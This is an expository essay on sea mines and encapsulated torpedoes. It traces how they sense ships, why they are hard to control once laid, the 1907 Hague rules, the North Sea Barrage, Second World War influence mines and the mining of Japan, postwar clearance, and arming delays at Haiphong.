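# Long-dwell undersea weapons that decide to engage without communication

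## What a long-dwell undersea weapon is and why no one can reach it

A long-dwell undersea weapon is left in the water for weeks or months and can attack at any point in that time without a further order. Most are sea mines. The U.S. Navy fact file *US Navy Mines* (2025) describes a sea mine as a self-contained explosive device for destroying ships and submarines. Navies lay mines to keep enemy vessels out of a stretch of water or to push them into one that suits the minelayer better. A smaller group, called encapsulated torpedoes, waits in the same way but releases a torpedo instead of exploding in place.

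These weapons differ from a gun or a missile in how much time passes between the last human act and the explosion. For a shell it is seconds. For some cruise missiles it is up to several hours, according to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015). For a mine it can be months, and the sea traffic around it may change completely in that time.

### The life of one mine

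The Quickstrike Mk 62 is a 500-pound aircraft bomb that the U.S. Navy converts into a mine for shallow water. It is one of many influence mines, which detect a ship's magnetic, acoustic, pressure or seismic effects and fire without contact. People make nearly all of their choices about an influence mine before it is laid. A commander picks the area and the kind of vessel to attack. Technicians then set the mine to match, choosing which sensor readings will fire it, how long it must wait before it can fire and, where the design allows, when it will shut down.

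An aircraft, ship or submarine lays the mine. The mine cannot fire during the arming delay, a set period after laying. Usually a clock ends the delay, and the mine is then armed. Nobody has to do anything at that point, and often nobody is near enough to know that the mine is armed.

From then on the sensors run, and most of the time nothing happens. The target detection device, the sensors and logic that determine whether a mine fires, compares each disturbance with the mine's settings. *Underwater Weapons*, a course text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes three kinds of disturbance: the magnetic field of the iron in a hull, the pressure wave of a moving ship, and the ship's sound. A mine may use any combination of them. Some mines also let a preset number of ships pass before they fire, so a ship can be sunk just after another of the same class has crossed safely.

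If the readings match the settings, the mine fires. If no matching vessel comes, the mine may eventually shut down in one of two ways. Sterilisation permanently disables the mine but leaves its explosive in place. Self-destruction blows it up at a set time or on a set condition. Here too, a timer or circuit carries out an instruction that someone gave before the mine was laid. A mine with neither feature, or with one that fails, stays dangerous until someone clears it or its parts fail.

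### Mines, torpedoes and the weapon in between

A bottom mine rests on the seabed and can break a ship's keel without touching it. A charge that goes off close beneath a ship produces a bubble of steam that lifts the middle of the hull. When the bubble collapses, the ship drops into the hollow with only its ends supported, and its own weight can break the keel. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, bottom mines are used against surface ships in shallow water and against submarines in deep water. A moored mine floats at a preset depth on a line from an anchor.

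A drifting mine has no anchor and goes where the current takes it. The course text leaves out drifting mines because, it says, international law prohibits them. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), issued jointly by the U.S. Marine Corps, Navy and Coast Guard, states a narrower rule: an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the navy that laid it loses control of it.

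A torpedo has its own motor and, in modern types, its own sonar. Normally a crew fires it at a ship they have already chosen. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the German Zaunkönig of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then used two hydrophones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The homing corrected the crew's aim, but the crew still had to choose a ship, because a torpedo fired into empty sea would have been wasted.

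An encapsulated torpedo sits in a moored or seabed container, which releases it when the container's sensors detect a target. The American CAPTOR of the Cold War worked this way, and so does Hammerhead, which the U.S. Navy listed in 2025 as still in development. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz identified a third, the PMK-2, as in service with Russia and China.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the torpedo begins a circular search after release, using active sonar, which sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. The container detects a target first, then the torpedo makes its own detection and pursues what it finds, so the explosion can take place well away from the first detection. In principle, the torpedo can also strike a different vessel if its sonar finds that one first. A bottom mine endangers ships that pass near it, so its position on a chart is a fair guide to the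 danger, but an encapsulated torpedo endangers ships as far away as it can search.

The hybrid is also hard to classify. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* notes that international law has no definition of a naval mine to compare it with.

### Why messages do not get through

Sea water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) puts the loss in salt water at about 100 decibels per metre for a 10 MHz signal, a ten-billion-fold drop in power with each metre; practical radio links under water typically reach less than a metre. Sound travels much further, but it is slow and carries little data. Low-frequency sound can cover tens or even hundreds of kilometres at tens to hundreds of bits per second, according to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart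 Ocean* (2024), while the higher frequencies that carry more data fade within a few kilometres or less. Each kilometre also adds about 0.67 seconds of delay, according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026). A question and its answer over 50 kilometres would therefore take more than a minute, during which a ship at 15 knots moves about 500 metres. Sending a one-megabyte sensor recording at 100 bits per second would take about 22 hours. An order that starts as a radio signal must first pass through a relay at or near the surface, where an enemy may find it. Any reply from the weapon makes a noise that a hydrophone within range can pick up. Published work is less clear on how easily an opponent could exploit such signals, though *Empirical characterization of the Translational acoustic-RF communication channel* (2026) cites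 a study of snooping on underwater communications with low-cost millimetre-wave radar.

"No one can reach it" is therefore a little too strong. A cable to the shore avoids most of the difficulty, and a nearby vessel can exchange sound signals with a weapon that has a receiver. But far from its own coast, a navy cannot count on a link good enough for a person to examine each contact and approve or forbid the attack before the ship has gone.

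Armed and controllable mines differ in how much they rely on that link. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook defines an armed mine as one that will detonate when its preset conditions, if any, are met. A controllable mine has no destructive capability until it receives an arming order, after which it is an armed mine like any other. A commander can therefore delay the decision until a war has begun or a fleet is approaching, and the order takes only one short message. The order does not let the commander decide whether to attack each ship that then comes within range, and the definition does not require that a second message be able to make the mine safe again. The law treats the two types differently in peacetime, largely because a controllable mine that has not received its order is no hazard to shipping.

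### Whether a mine is autonomous

An autonomous weapon, in the most widely used sense, selects and engages (applies force to) a target without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense adopted wording of this kind in 2012. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2023 version the most commonly cited definition but notes that none is universally accepted. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), but adds that information from sensors triggers the force, based on a generalised "target profile" that describes a type of target. Both details closely fit a mine.

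An influence mine of the 1940s passes this test. Once a person has laid it and it has armed, it explodes when a ship's magnetic field changes a sensor's reading in a way that meets a preset condition. Nobody chose that ship or knew when it would come. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones, and says that a weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to qualify.

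Others think that this stretches the word too far. Frank Sauer, a German security researcher, requires a weapon to select its targets. He argues in *An Ethical Mine Field* (2024) that a tripwire mine selects nothing because it is only ever on or off. He does grant a crude autonomy to anti-tank mines that sense something about the target, such as a German mine with a fibre-optic cable laid across the road. A car can cross the cable safely, but a tank compresses it enough to fire the weapon. Applied to sea mines, his criterion would exclude a simple contact mine but include an influence mine whose settings distinguish one kind of ship from another.

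The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* sets a higher bar for full autonomy. It says existing naval mines do not meet it because human programmers define the acoustic signatures the mines respond to. A signature is the pattern of sound, magnetism or pressure that identifies a vessel. Programmers do define the signatures, but the argument does not address who checks a particular ship against them. By this standard, a far more capable weapon would also not be fully autonomous if people had written its target list.

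Scharre and Horowitz offer the most practical reason for leaving mines out. A mine is extremely simple and therefore predictable, it stays put, and the people who laid it know where it is. They also warn that a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons probably misses what is new. Yet they treat a machine's complexity as separate from the human's role in operating it, and they say that mines, like toasters, run with the human "out of the loop". They make an exception for the encapsulated torpedo, which they regard as closer to a loitering munition (a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target) than to a traditional mine.

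Their reasons for the exclusion weaken the longer a weapon stays under water. A simple trigger responds the same way in the sixth month as on the first day if its parts hold up, but the ships passing over it may not be the ones its owner expected. Scharre and Horowitz note that control over a mine depends on accurate records and on holding the territory where it lies, but a navy that mines an enemy's approaches does not hold that territory. The trigger's simplicity affects how well the weapon performs, but the select-and-engage test is more useful for a weapon that waits for months because it identifies the most important fact, that no person is there when a particular ship comes into range.

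Saying that a mine "decides" to fire means that a circuit or program applies a rule, not that the mine makes decisions as a commander does. The ICRC insists that a human always takes the decision to attack, and it treats the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, after which the weapon needs no further human action. On this view, the person who activates the weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

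That demand is hard to meet for a weapon that lasts for months, and whether anyone can meet it depends on three properties of the weapon. The first is discrimination, or how well the target detection device tells the intended kind of target from a ferry, a tanker or a neutral warship. The second is the period of danger, from the end of the arming delay to the shutdown, which determines how far ahead the commander has to see. The third is deactivation, by a timer, an order or a clearance crew, and how anyone can know that it has worked. The United States mined Haiphong and other North Vietnamese waters in 1972, and its forces had to clear every mined area the following year. According to War on the Rocks, most of the mines had already sterilised themselves.

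## Contact mines and the Hague rules, 1904 to 1918

A contact mine explodes when any ship's hull strikes it. States first wrote rules for sea mines in response to a series of sinkings off the coast of China between 1904 and 1906. Because a contact mine cannot distinguish a battleship from a ferry, the rules dealt mainly with how long a mine stays dangerous and how it becomes safe.

### Mines adrift off China

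Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 over Manchuria and Korea. Their navies laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines in and around the approaches to Port Arthur, the Russian base on the Yellow Sea. The estimate comes from a U.S. Navy memorandum enclosed with the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906). The mines were reportedly moored with chains, which rusted or wore through, especially in winter storms. A mine floated to the surface if its chain broke close to it, and a lookout could see it there in calm weather, but if the chain broke near the seabed, the weight of the loose chain held the mine out of sight under water.

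Ships reported 100 to 150 drifting mines to port captains on the China coast, which the memorandum calls a small percentage of those adrift. In September 1905 an American squadron steamed safely past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

The memorandum lists 19 ships known to have sunk this way. Twelve belonged to countries that were not in the war: five were Chinese, four British, two German and one American. Three of the losses date from 1906, after the war had ended. Nineteen is a minimum, and such a list probably misses most fishing boats. China told the Hague conference that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, according to *The Peace Conference* (1907), a cable report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. That figure is rough, because the report gives no breakdown and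 China was arguing for tighter rules at the time.

The Chinese government tried to hunt the mines down. *Minister Rockhill to the Secretary of State* forwards a Chinese note that describes a reward of 2,000 taels of silver for each mine captured. The navy also put gunnery students and petty officers on 11 merchant ships with small guns. The most successful of them destroyed six mines in a few months, out of the thousands laid.

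In August 1906 the French chargé d'affaires in Washington, prompted by the Paris chamber of commerce, asked whether the United States would support an international agreement on mines. The Secretary of State was inclined to support one. He argued that holding the minelayer liable for damage solved nothing, because nobody could establish whose mine had sunk a particular ship. Two navies had mined the same waters, and the explosion destroyed most of the evidence. He concluded that a navy's duty was to improve its contact mines so that they could not endanger everyone else.

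### The bargain of 1907

Mines are cheap and can sink the most expensive ships, so a weaker navy gains more from them than a stronger one. Britain, which had the strongest navy, tried at the Second Hague Peace Conference to outlaw automatic contact mines in the open sea, beyond the territorial waters of the states at war. *Naval mines* (Letts, 2017) cites the view that Britain wanted to preserve its naval dominance and that most of the other states would not give up such an effective weapon. China supported Britain because mines had killed Chinese people.

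According to Chatham House, the emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and for slowing a pursuer. By early September, the Otago Daily Times' *The Peace Convention* (1907) was reporting that Germany, Russia, France and possibly the United States were refusing precautions that Britain and Japan considered imperative.

In its 1906 advice, the US Navy Department opposed a complete ban on mines because the country had a long coast and mines were a cheap way to defend its harbours. But it wanted to prohibit unanchored contact mines altogether. It thought a rule that allowed them for "a limited time" would only produce arguments about how long that was. The department also said the neutral's right came first even when a fleet fled into a harbour and hastily mined the channel behind it.

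The delegates signed Hague Convention VIII on 18 October 1907. According to its preamble, states could not yet forbid automatic contact mines, and the rules were a stopgap until better ones were possible. The states that wanted restrictions secured safety features and some duties to warn of mines and remove them, but the convention still allowed minelaying states to use the weapon and set no limit on its use in the open sea.

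### What the rules require

The convention applies to "automatic contact mines", which explode when something touches them, without an operator. It does not cover mines that an observer fires from the shore, and lawyers still disagree about whether it covers influence mines.

Article 1, in the text that the State Department publishes, sets three requirements for the mechanism. The first is that an unanchored mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it, so the mine needs a clock or some other part that reliably disables it. Chatham House explains that the hour lets a warship drop mines behind it while it escapes, and limits the danger to other shipping. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts about two nautical miles in that time. However, the article does not define control, and a minelayer that stays within sight of its mines might claim that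 the hour has not begun.

Article 1 requires an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, a direct response to the Yellow Sea sinkings. The mine therefore needs a part that responds when the mooring fails, such as a switch that stays live only while the line pulls on it. The Port Arthur chains suggest that such a switch might fail, because a chain that breaks near the seabed still pulls on the mine with its own weight. Article 1 also allows a mine to stay live indefinitely if its mooring holds.

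A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed, so a mechanism has to sink it or make its warhead safe at the end of the run.

Chatham House treats the rules on drifting mines as an expression of the principle of distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones. That reading is generous, because a live contact mine can sink any ship that hits it, and complying with Article 1 does not make it better at recognising a warship. The article limits how long drifting mines remain dangerous and confines the danger from anchored mines to the place where they were laid.

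Article 2 forbids a navy to lay automatic contact mines off the enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes the rule very easy to evade. Almost any port that handles merchant ships can also shelter a patrol boat, load troops or supply coal to a fleet. A navy that names stopping one of these activities as a second object has complied, even if nearly every ship it expects to sink is a merchant ship. Inspecting the minefield would not reveal the navy's purpose, because the same mines in the same places would serve either one. The evidence is in the navy's orders, which it has every reason to keep secret. The rule also applies only off the enemy's coast and ports, so it does not cover trade routes across the open sea.

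Germany and France, two of the main naval powers, signed with reservations against Article 2, according to the FCDO's *International Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1910), the official British text. Germany kept its reservation when it ratified in 1909. Siam and the Dominican Republic made reservations against the one-hour rule. Britain, which had failed to get a ban on mining the open sea, added a declaration that it could still contest the legality of an act that the convention did not prohibit.

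Article 3 requires navies that lay anchored mines to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. It does not specify the time limit, so a navy can comply with a timer, a clearance crew or, arguably, a sincere attempt at either. If nobody is watching the mines any longer, the navy must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". A warning to neutral captains also reaches the enemy, and the navy that laid the mines decides when military needs allow one. By contrast, Article 4 requires a neutral state that mines its own coast to notify shipowners in advance.

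Article 5 requires each state to do its utmost to remove its mines when the war ends. If it has mined the other side's coast, it must hand over the positions, and each state then clears its own waters. To comply, a navy must record the positions when it lays the mines.

Article 6 softens many of these rules. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", again with no deadline. The U.S. Navy admitted in 1906 that its own anchored contact mine would be dangerous under some conditions if it broke adrift, but thought it would not be difficult to alter.

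### A treaty that did not formally apply

Article 7 limits the convention to wars in which every belligerent is a party. Russia, which was in the First World War from its first days, never joined (Plotnikov 2025, *International Law on Naval Mines*). Bulgaria, which entered in 1915, had signed, but the Dutch government's treaty table shows no ratification (Verdragenbank, *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*). A single belligerent outside the convention was enough to release all the others from it, including Britain, Germany and the United States, which had all ratified.

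The timetable for revision also failed. The convention took effect on 26 January 1910 for an initial seven years, and the parties had promised to reopen the question of mines six months before that period ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. The third conference never met, so the talks were due in July 1916, during the war.

So the war can't show whether states would have obeyed the convention as binding law, only what happened to the things the rules were meant to control when navies laid far more mines than in 1904.

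### The North Sea Barrage

By 1917 Britain alone was using about 7,000 mines a month, according to the U.S. Navy's *The Northern Barrage and Other Mining Activities* (1920). German submarines were then sinking merchant ships at a rate the Allies could not sustain. American officers proposed to shut the submarines inside the North Sea with a barrier from Scotland to Norway. The British Admiralty at first called the idea "quite unpracticable", largely because of the distance, the depth and the number of patrol ships required. Its supporters accepted that some submarines would get through but argued that even a partly effective barrier would win the war.

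American minelayers began work on 8 June 1918 and made 15 expeditions over five months. The U.S. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attacking the U-Boat* gives a total of about 70,000 anchored mines, each with 300 pounds of explosive. According to the command's *The Northern Barrage*, a steel hull could fire the American mine by touching the copper antenna above it, without striking the mine itself.

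A May 1917 plan placed the barrier 35 to 200 feet below the surface so that surface ships could pass over it safely, but the finished barrage extended from near the surface to 240 feet. A neutral steamer there was safe only if its captain knew where the mines were and avoided them. Article 2 did not prohibit the barrage, since its intended targets were submarines and it was nowhere near a German port. Britain helped lay it, although eleven years earlier it had wanted to ban such mines from the open sea.

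Nearly 8 per cent of the American mines exploded prematurely. The Americans laid 56,611 mines, and 52,219 were left after 4,392 premature explosions, according to the U.S. Navy's *Summary of Final Clearance Sweep, Sept. 8 to 30* (1920). Although a premature explosion is not an attack on the wrong ship and may harm no one if the minelayers have moved off, it means that the firing mechanism could work without a target. The safety of neutrals depended on that mechanism working properly.

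The U.S. Navy history credits the barrage with six submarines, two of them only "probable", or about one for every 12,000 mines. This ratio leaves out any submarine that turned back or took a longer route, so it understates what the barrage achieved, though nobody can say by how much.

### Clearing the barrage

At the end of October 1918, shortly before the armistice, the Allies agreed that each belligerent should clear its own territorial waters, while Britain and the United States would clear the barrage. This broadly followed Article 5. In December 1918 two wooden sailing vessels, with every exposed nail head covered in wood, made a test sweep and set off six mines, which showed that the mines were still live. Steel sweepers could not enter the barrage until an American ensign devised electrical protection for their hulls.

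Most of the clearance took place between April and September 1919. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Sweeping the Northern Barrage* reports that mines kept getting tangled in the sweep wires and exploding close to the ship, and that one explosion could set off other mines up to a mile away. On 12 July, eight months after the fighting stopped, a mine sank the trawler *Richard Bulkeley* and killed seven of its crew. In all, 11 people died in the operation, and 23 ships were damaged or destroyed.

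The Navy's own totals contradict the same account's claim that the sweepers left no mine unexploded or unaccounted for. Of the 52,219 American mines that survived the premature explosions, the sweepers accounted for 21,295, or about 41 per cent (the U.S. Navy summary prints 42.7, which does not match its own counts). Almost 31,000 mines were missing.

Most of the mines had probably gone before the sweepers arrived. The first expedition, in the spring, found only about a quarter of the mines laid in its area. In the final sweep, crews found no mines on five of the last six days for which the summary gives results. The claim of a complete clearance is therefore plausible if it means that few mines remained in place. Some of the missing mines may have sunk or exploded during the winter, and others may have broken adrift. A drifting mine was harmless, as Article 1 required, if its safety device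 had worked, but a captain who met one had no safe way to find out.

The harm mines did to neutral shipping is harder to establish for the whole war than for 1904 to 1906. The U.S. Navy history gives merchant losses of 800,000 tons for April 1917 alone, but this figure appears in its account of the submarine campaign and does not separate ships sunk by mines or ships under neutral flags. The clearance summary counts mines, not merchant ships. The warnings to mariners give some idea of how long the danger lasted. By 3 February 1921, more than two years after the armistice, the Navy's Hydrographic Office had received 413 of them, and more were still being issued.

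## How influence mines sense a ship, 1917 to 1945

The American mine of 1918 fired only when a steel hull touched its case or its copper antenna. In the same war, Britain built the M Sinker, which reacted to a ship's magnetism without contact, according to The Engineer's *November 1945*. The U.S. Navy also developed a magnetic firing device, which Duncan (1962) calls "toylike" in *America's Use of Sea Mines*. The device responded to the strength of the magnetic field around it, and the Earth's own field varies from place to place. A device set for one latitude would fire as soon as it armed if a crew laid it 100 or 150 miles to the north or south.

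Designers of other influence mines faced the same kind of problem. Magnetism, noise and pressure in the sea all vary even when no ship is near, so designers had to find a change that a ship causes and very little else does.

### What the sensors measure

The Earth's magnetic field magnetises a ship's steel hull. Some of this magnetism changes as soon as the ship turns or sails elsewhere. The rest is more lasting, and the hull acquires it by staying in one position for a long time, as it does in a building yard. A mine beneath the ship detects both kinds added to the Earth's own field.

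In the German mines of 1939, a magnet balanced on a knife edge, and springs adjusted themselves after the mine was laid to hold the magnet level in the local field. A ship passing overhead tilted the magnet and closed an electrical contact. Britain brought a different type into service the same year, according to Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines*. It used a coil of wire wound on a rod. The voltage in such a coil depends on how fast the magnetic flux Φ through it changes: V = −N dΦ/dt, where N is the number of turns. A steady field produces no voltage, however strong it is, so the mine needs no adjustment for its location. But rocking the coil in a steady field does produce a voltage. Duncan reports that waves often moved a moored mine enough to fire it, so the laboratory used its coil devices only in mines that rest on the bottom.

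An acoustic mine detects ships with a microphone. Propellers make a low thumping noise, and the hull radiates the noise of the machinery inside. Filters in the mine can pass some frequencies and block others, but breaking waves, fish and distant explosions can all resemble a ship, and the same ship sounds different at another speed or over another kind of seabed. Loudness is also a poor guide to distance, because a noisy ship far away can sound as loud as a quiet one nearby. Duncan concedes that the laboratory could not satisfactorily control how close a ship would be when its early acoustic mines fired.

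A pressure mine measures the pressure of the water above it. As a ship passes over, the pressure rises slightly under the bow, drops below normal under the hull and rises again under the stern. The size of the change depends on the ship's size and speed and on the depth of the water. Tides also change the pressure, but so slowly that a designer can make the mine compensate. Waves and underwater explosions are harder to exclude because they change the pressure quickly.

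The laboratory also considered detecting a ship by its gravity, its shadow or the electric currents that its different metals set up in salt water, but it put all three methods aside.

### Requiring two signals

Waves could too easily fire a mine that had only a pressure sensor, so the laboratory added a magnetic device. The mine then ignored a change in pressure unless it also detected a magnetic change, which would come from a ship's iron rather than from waves.

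Suppose engineers put a magnetic sensor and a pressure sensor on the seabed, without any explosive, and record what sets them off. Over a month, 100 target ships pass overhead, and 1,000 other disturbances occur with no ship nearby. The magnetic sensor responds to 90 per cent of the ships and 2 per cent of the disturbances, and the pressure sensor responds to 80 per cent and 10 per cent. If the two sensors err independently, both respond to 72 per cent of the ships (0.90 × 0.80) and 0.2 per cent of the disturbances (0.02 × 0.10). Requiring both to respond therefore produces fewer false alarms than using either sensor alone, but misses more ships.

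| | Magnetic alone | Pressure alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to 100 target ships | 90 | 80 | 72 |
| Responses to 1,000 other disturbances | 20 | 100 | 2 |

Compared with the magnetic sensor alone, the pair reduces false responses from 20 to 2 but misses 28 ships instead of 10. The reduction in false responses depends on the sensors making mistakes at different times. If ten nearby explosions trigger both sensors, one by pressure and the other by jolting it, the pair's false responses rise from 2 to 12.

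Suppose 100 neutral freighters of the same size and build cross the same spot at the same speed. The pair of sensors responds to 72 of them, as it does to the targets. Adding a microphone would not help much, because a neutral engine sounds like an enemy one. Combining sensors helps a mine tell ships from waves, but a ship's magnetic field, noise and pressure don't show which country it belongs to.

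Duncan describes large ships as the most valuable targets. Designers could distinguish them from small ships to some extent by making the magnetic device less sensitive, or by having it require two or three changes in the field within a set interval. But to the device, a big freighter can resemble a big warship, and a ship can resemble a smaller one if its crew has degaussed it, cancelling much of its magnetism.

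### The contest over the magnetic mine

German aircraft first laid magnetic mines on 20 November 1939, according to *Mines Away!* (Chilstrom, 1993), a study by a U.S. Air Force officer. Nine seaplanes set out for the Thames Estuary, but five turned back and the other four laid seven mines. Crews laid 34 more over the next two days, two of them in shallow water.

At ten o'clock on the night of 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness, on the estuary, saw an aircraft drop a mine. According to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, they took it for a parachutist and waded out until the tide forced them back. *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand*, a magazine article of August 1940, says gunners there fired a few shots at it, luckily without effect. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry and a team from HMS Vernon, the Royal Navy's torpedo and mining school, disarmed the mine at low tide. The physicist Albert Wood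 and two assistants then took its fuze apart at Portsmouth, according to the Australian War Memorial, which dates the drop to 23 November.

British scientists already understood magnetic mines because they had built their own. Now they also had the enemy's mechanism to study, which Chilstrom says sped up the work on countermeasures.

One defence against magnetic mines was degaussing, named after the gauss, a unit of magnetic field. Electricians wrapped coils of cable around a ship and ran a current through them to produce a field opposite to the ship's own. The right current depended on where the ship was, so the U.S. Navy fitted several coils that a captain could switch on in different combinations. One commanding officer turned the current off after bringing his ship into port, and a mine promptly blew it up. During the war, American yards fitted nearly 13,000 ships at a cost of about $300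 million, or roughly $23,000 each. By 1942 engineers could have cancelled more of each ship's field, but magnetic mines were sinking so few ships that the extra copper and labour weren't worth it. The laboratory also used the measurements that helped hide Allied ships to work out how sensitive its own mines should be.

Navies also had to find a new way to sweep, because a bottom mine has no mooring for a sweep wire to cut. Sweepers tried to set off the mines from a safe distance by imitating a ship, using electric cables for magnetic mines and noisemakers for acoustic ones. Mine designers responded by making the firing conditions harder to imitate. A magnetic mine could be set to fire only if the magnetic field changed in one direction and then the other within a certain time. If the sweepers got the timing wrong, they set off no mines, or set off some and left others with different settings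 live.

Ship counters, which let a preset number of ships pass, also left sweepers unsure whether a channel was clear. If a crew swept a channel five times and nothing exploded, they knew that no mine there was set to fire on the fifth signal or sooner, but a mine set for the sixth would fire under the next ship. Arming clocks caused similar doubt by keeping some mines inactive until the sweepers had left.

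A counter does not improve a mine's recognition of its target. It may count a sweep, a neutral steamer or a false signal as it would a warship, so the order of the traffic largely determines which ship the mine sinks.

The pressure-magnetic mine was the hardest to sweep. During the war nobody found a satisfactory way to reproduce a ship's pressure change except by sending a ship. Both sides delayed using pressure mines for fear that the enemy would copy them. The Germans waited until the Allies invaded Europe in 1944, and the Americans until 1945.

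Minesweeping heavily burdened the defender even when few ships sank. Chilstrom reports that British bombers laid 47,307 mines, using about 5 per cent of their sorties, and that the Royal Air Force claimed 762 ships sunk and 196 damaged. By 1945 minesweeping made up 40 per cent of the German Navy's activity.

### The mining of Japan

American B-29 bombers began mining Japan's home waters on 27 March 1945, starting with the Shimonoseki Strait, the western exit from the Inland Sea. By mid-August they had flown 1,528 sorties and laid 12,053 mines in the target areas, with 15 aircraft lost, according to Sallagar's RAND Corporation history, *Lessons from an Aerial Mining Campaign (Operation "Starvation")* (1974).

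Before the bombers took off, a naval unit on the island of Tinian changed the settings of about 80 per cent of the mines to defeat Japanese sweeps and pick out the largest ships. The bomber command reasoned in its report that a mine that sank a 10,000-ton ship earned "ten times the profit" of one that sank a 1,000-ton ship. Sallagar thinks favouring large ships was a mistake in the early weeks, when the Japanese kept ships in port until a channel had been swept. Settings that sank the small minesweepers would have kept the ships there longer.

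The planners chose target ships by tonnage, and more than 60 per cent of Japanese merchant shipping was in vessels of 4,000 tons or more. A mine set not to fire under small hulls was more likely to detonate under a large merchant ship than under a naval minesweeper.

Sources disagree widely on how many ships the mines hit. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's monthly figures, which Sallagar calls the best available, add up to 293 merchant ships "sunk or damaged", totaling 672,000 tons. Wikipedia's *Operation Starvation* gives 670 ships sunk or damaged, totaling more than 1.25 million tons. The U.S. Navy credits the campaign with "the sinking of 650 Japanese ships", but it probably left out "or damaged", since its number is so close to Wikipedia's. Sallagar makes the same slip with the total for April and May, which is 103 ships sunk or damaged in a table but 103 sunk in the text.

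The figures differ partly because many Japanese records burned or disappeared, some counts left out small vessels, and the Japanese often blamed a torpedo when they were unsure what had hit a ship. Wartime estimates could also be too high. The bomber command credited the first phase with 35 ships sunk, but a postwar analysis found 18 sunk or disabled. The survey's total of 293 is therefore the safer figure for merchant ships, though it may be low and does not show how many sank. That is one ship hit for about every 41 mines, compared with one for every 18 using Wikipedia's figures.

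The mines did much of their damage without exploding, because even a suspicion of mines could stop traffic while sweepers searched. Cargo through Kobe and Osaka fell from 320,000 tons in March to 44,000 in July. The average Japanese diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,680 by that summer, although submarines had already sunk much of the merchant fleet and bombing had destroyed food stocks. The U.S. Naval Institute cites a Bombing Survey estimate that as many as 7 million civilians might have starved if the war had lasted another year.

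Hunger was one aim of the campaign, which was meant to stop imports of food and raw materials and to cut off Japan's armed forces. The first mines supported the invasion of Okinawa. Intercepting commercial shipping was therefore not the campaign's "sole object", so Article 2 of the 1907 convention would have been little obstacle even if it had covered influence mines.

The mines could not exclude ships carrying passengers either. In the first days of July 1945, a mine laid by a B-29 sank a ship near the Shimonoseki Strait and killed 84 passengers and three crew, according to Wikipedia's *List of shipwrecks in July 1945*.

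### Clearance and losses after the war

Even with good records, the sweepers knew only roughly where the American mines were. The B-29s dropped them by parachute at night, with normal errors of one to two miles, and some fell on land. Because the mines had ship counters, several sweeps without an explosion did not prove a channel safe. Many mines had also exploded prematurely, so nobody could find how many remained by subtracting the ships hit from the mines laid.

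In Europe the International Central Mine Clearance Board coordinated clearance through regional boards, such as the one for the waters off Albania and Greece, according to Vernon Link. Sweepers died in this work, as they had in 1919. HMS Kurd struck a mine off the Lizard in Cornwall in July 1945, two months after the war in Europe ended, and 16 of its crew died, according to The Wreck of the Week's *Diary of the Second World War*. *Mine Hazards during Mine Clearance Operations by the RAN* (Turner, 2016) records that Australia lost four men when a mine sank HMAS Warrnambool during sweeping, and three more in attempts to make mines safe by hand.

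Mines endangered merchant ships and fishing boats for years after the war. In August 1946, a year after Japan's surrender, a New York Times headline warned that 30,000 Japanese mines were loose. *U.S. Merchant Ships Sunk or Damaged by Mines in World War II*, which cites the headline, lists American losses up to 1950. The Ramsgate trawler *Volante* hit a mine in the Thames Estuary that year and exploded, though everyone aboard escaped. The Wreck of the Week counts *Volante* and HMS Kurd as the last ships lost to Second World War weapons in English waters. After the First World War, such losses had continued until 1925.

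These cases do not give a worldwide total of civilian losses or distinguish influence mines from contact mines. The mines described as "loose" in 1946 were probably moored mines that had broken free, since a bottom mine has no mooring to break. A bottom mine stays roughly where it sank, but its explosive can remain dangerous long after its battery has failed. In 2019 Royal Navy divers lifted a German parachute mine, still holding 697 kilograms of explosive, from a wreck in the Thames Estuary and towed it five miles to Shoeburyness, where they blew it up. The lifting and towing took six days and about 20 dives.

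## Arming delays and self-deactivation, from 1940 to the present

A navy that can't reach its mines after laying them can still set in advance when they arm and when they deactivate. In the Second World War, arming clocks mostly helped mines outlast the minesweepers. The United States set both times on the mines it laid in 1972 at Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The clearance the following year gave some idea of how well the settings had worked.

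### Time to get away

A short arming delay lets the aircraft or ship that lays a mine get clear of it. A delay of several days can also protect neutral ships, but if their captains don't hear about it, they will keep using the channel until the mine arms, and the delay will help only those that happen to pass before then.

Admiral Thomas Moorer, then head of the U.S. Navy, submitted a plan for mining Haiphong three years before the mining took place. The plan called for a 72-hour delay on the mines so that foreign ships could leave (Moorer, 1969). It also used destructors, which are 500-pound aircraft bombs fitted with a mine's firing device. Their delay could not exceed 24 hours, so aircraft would drop them no sooner than 48 hours after the first mines. A destructor dropped at hour 48 with the full delay would arm at hour 72, at the same time as the first mines.

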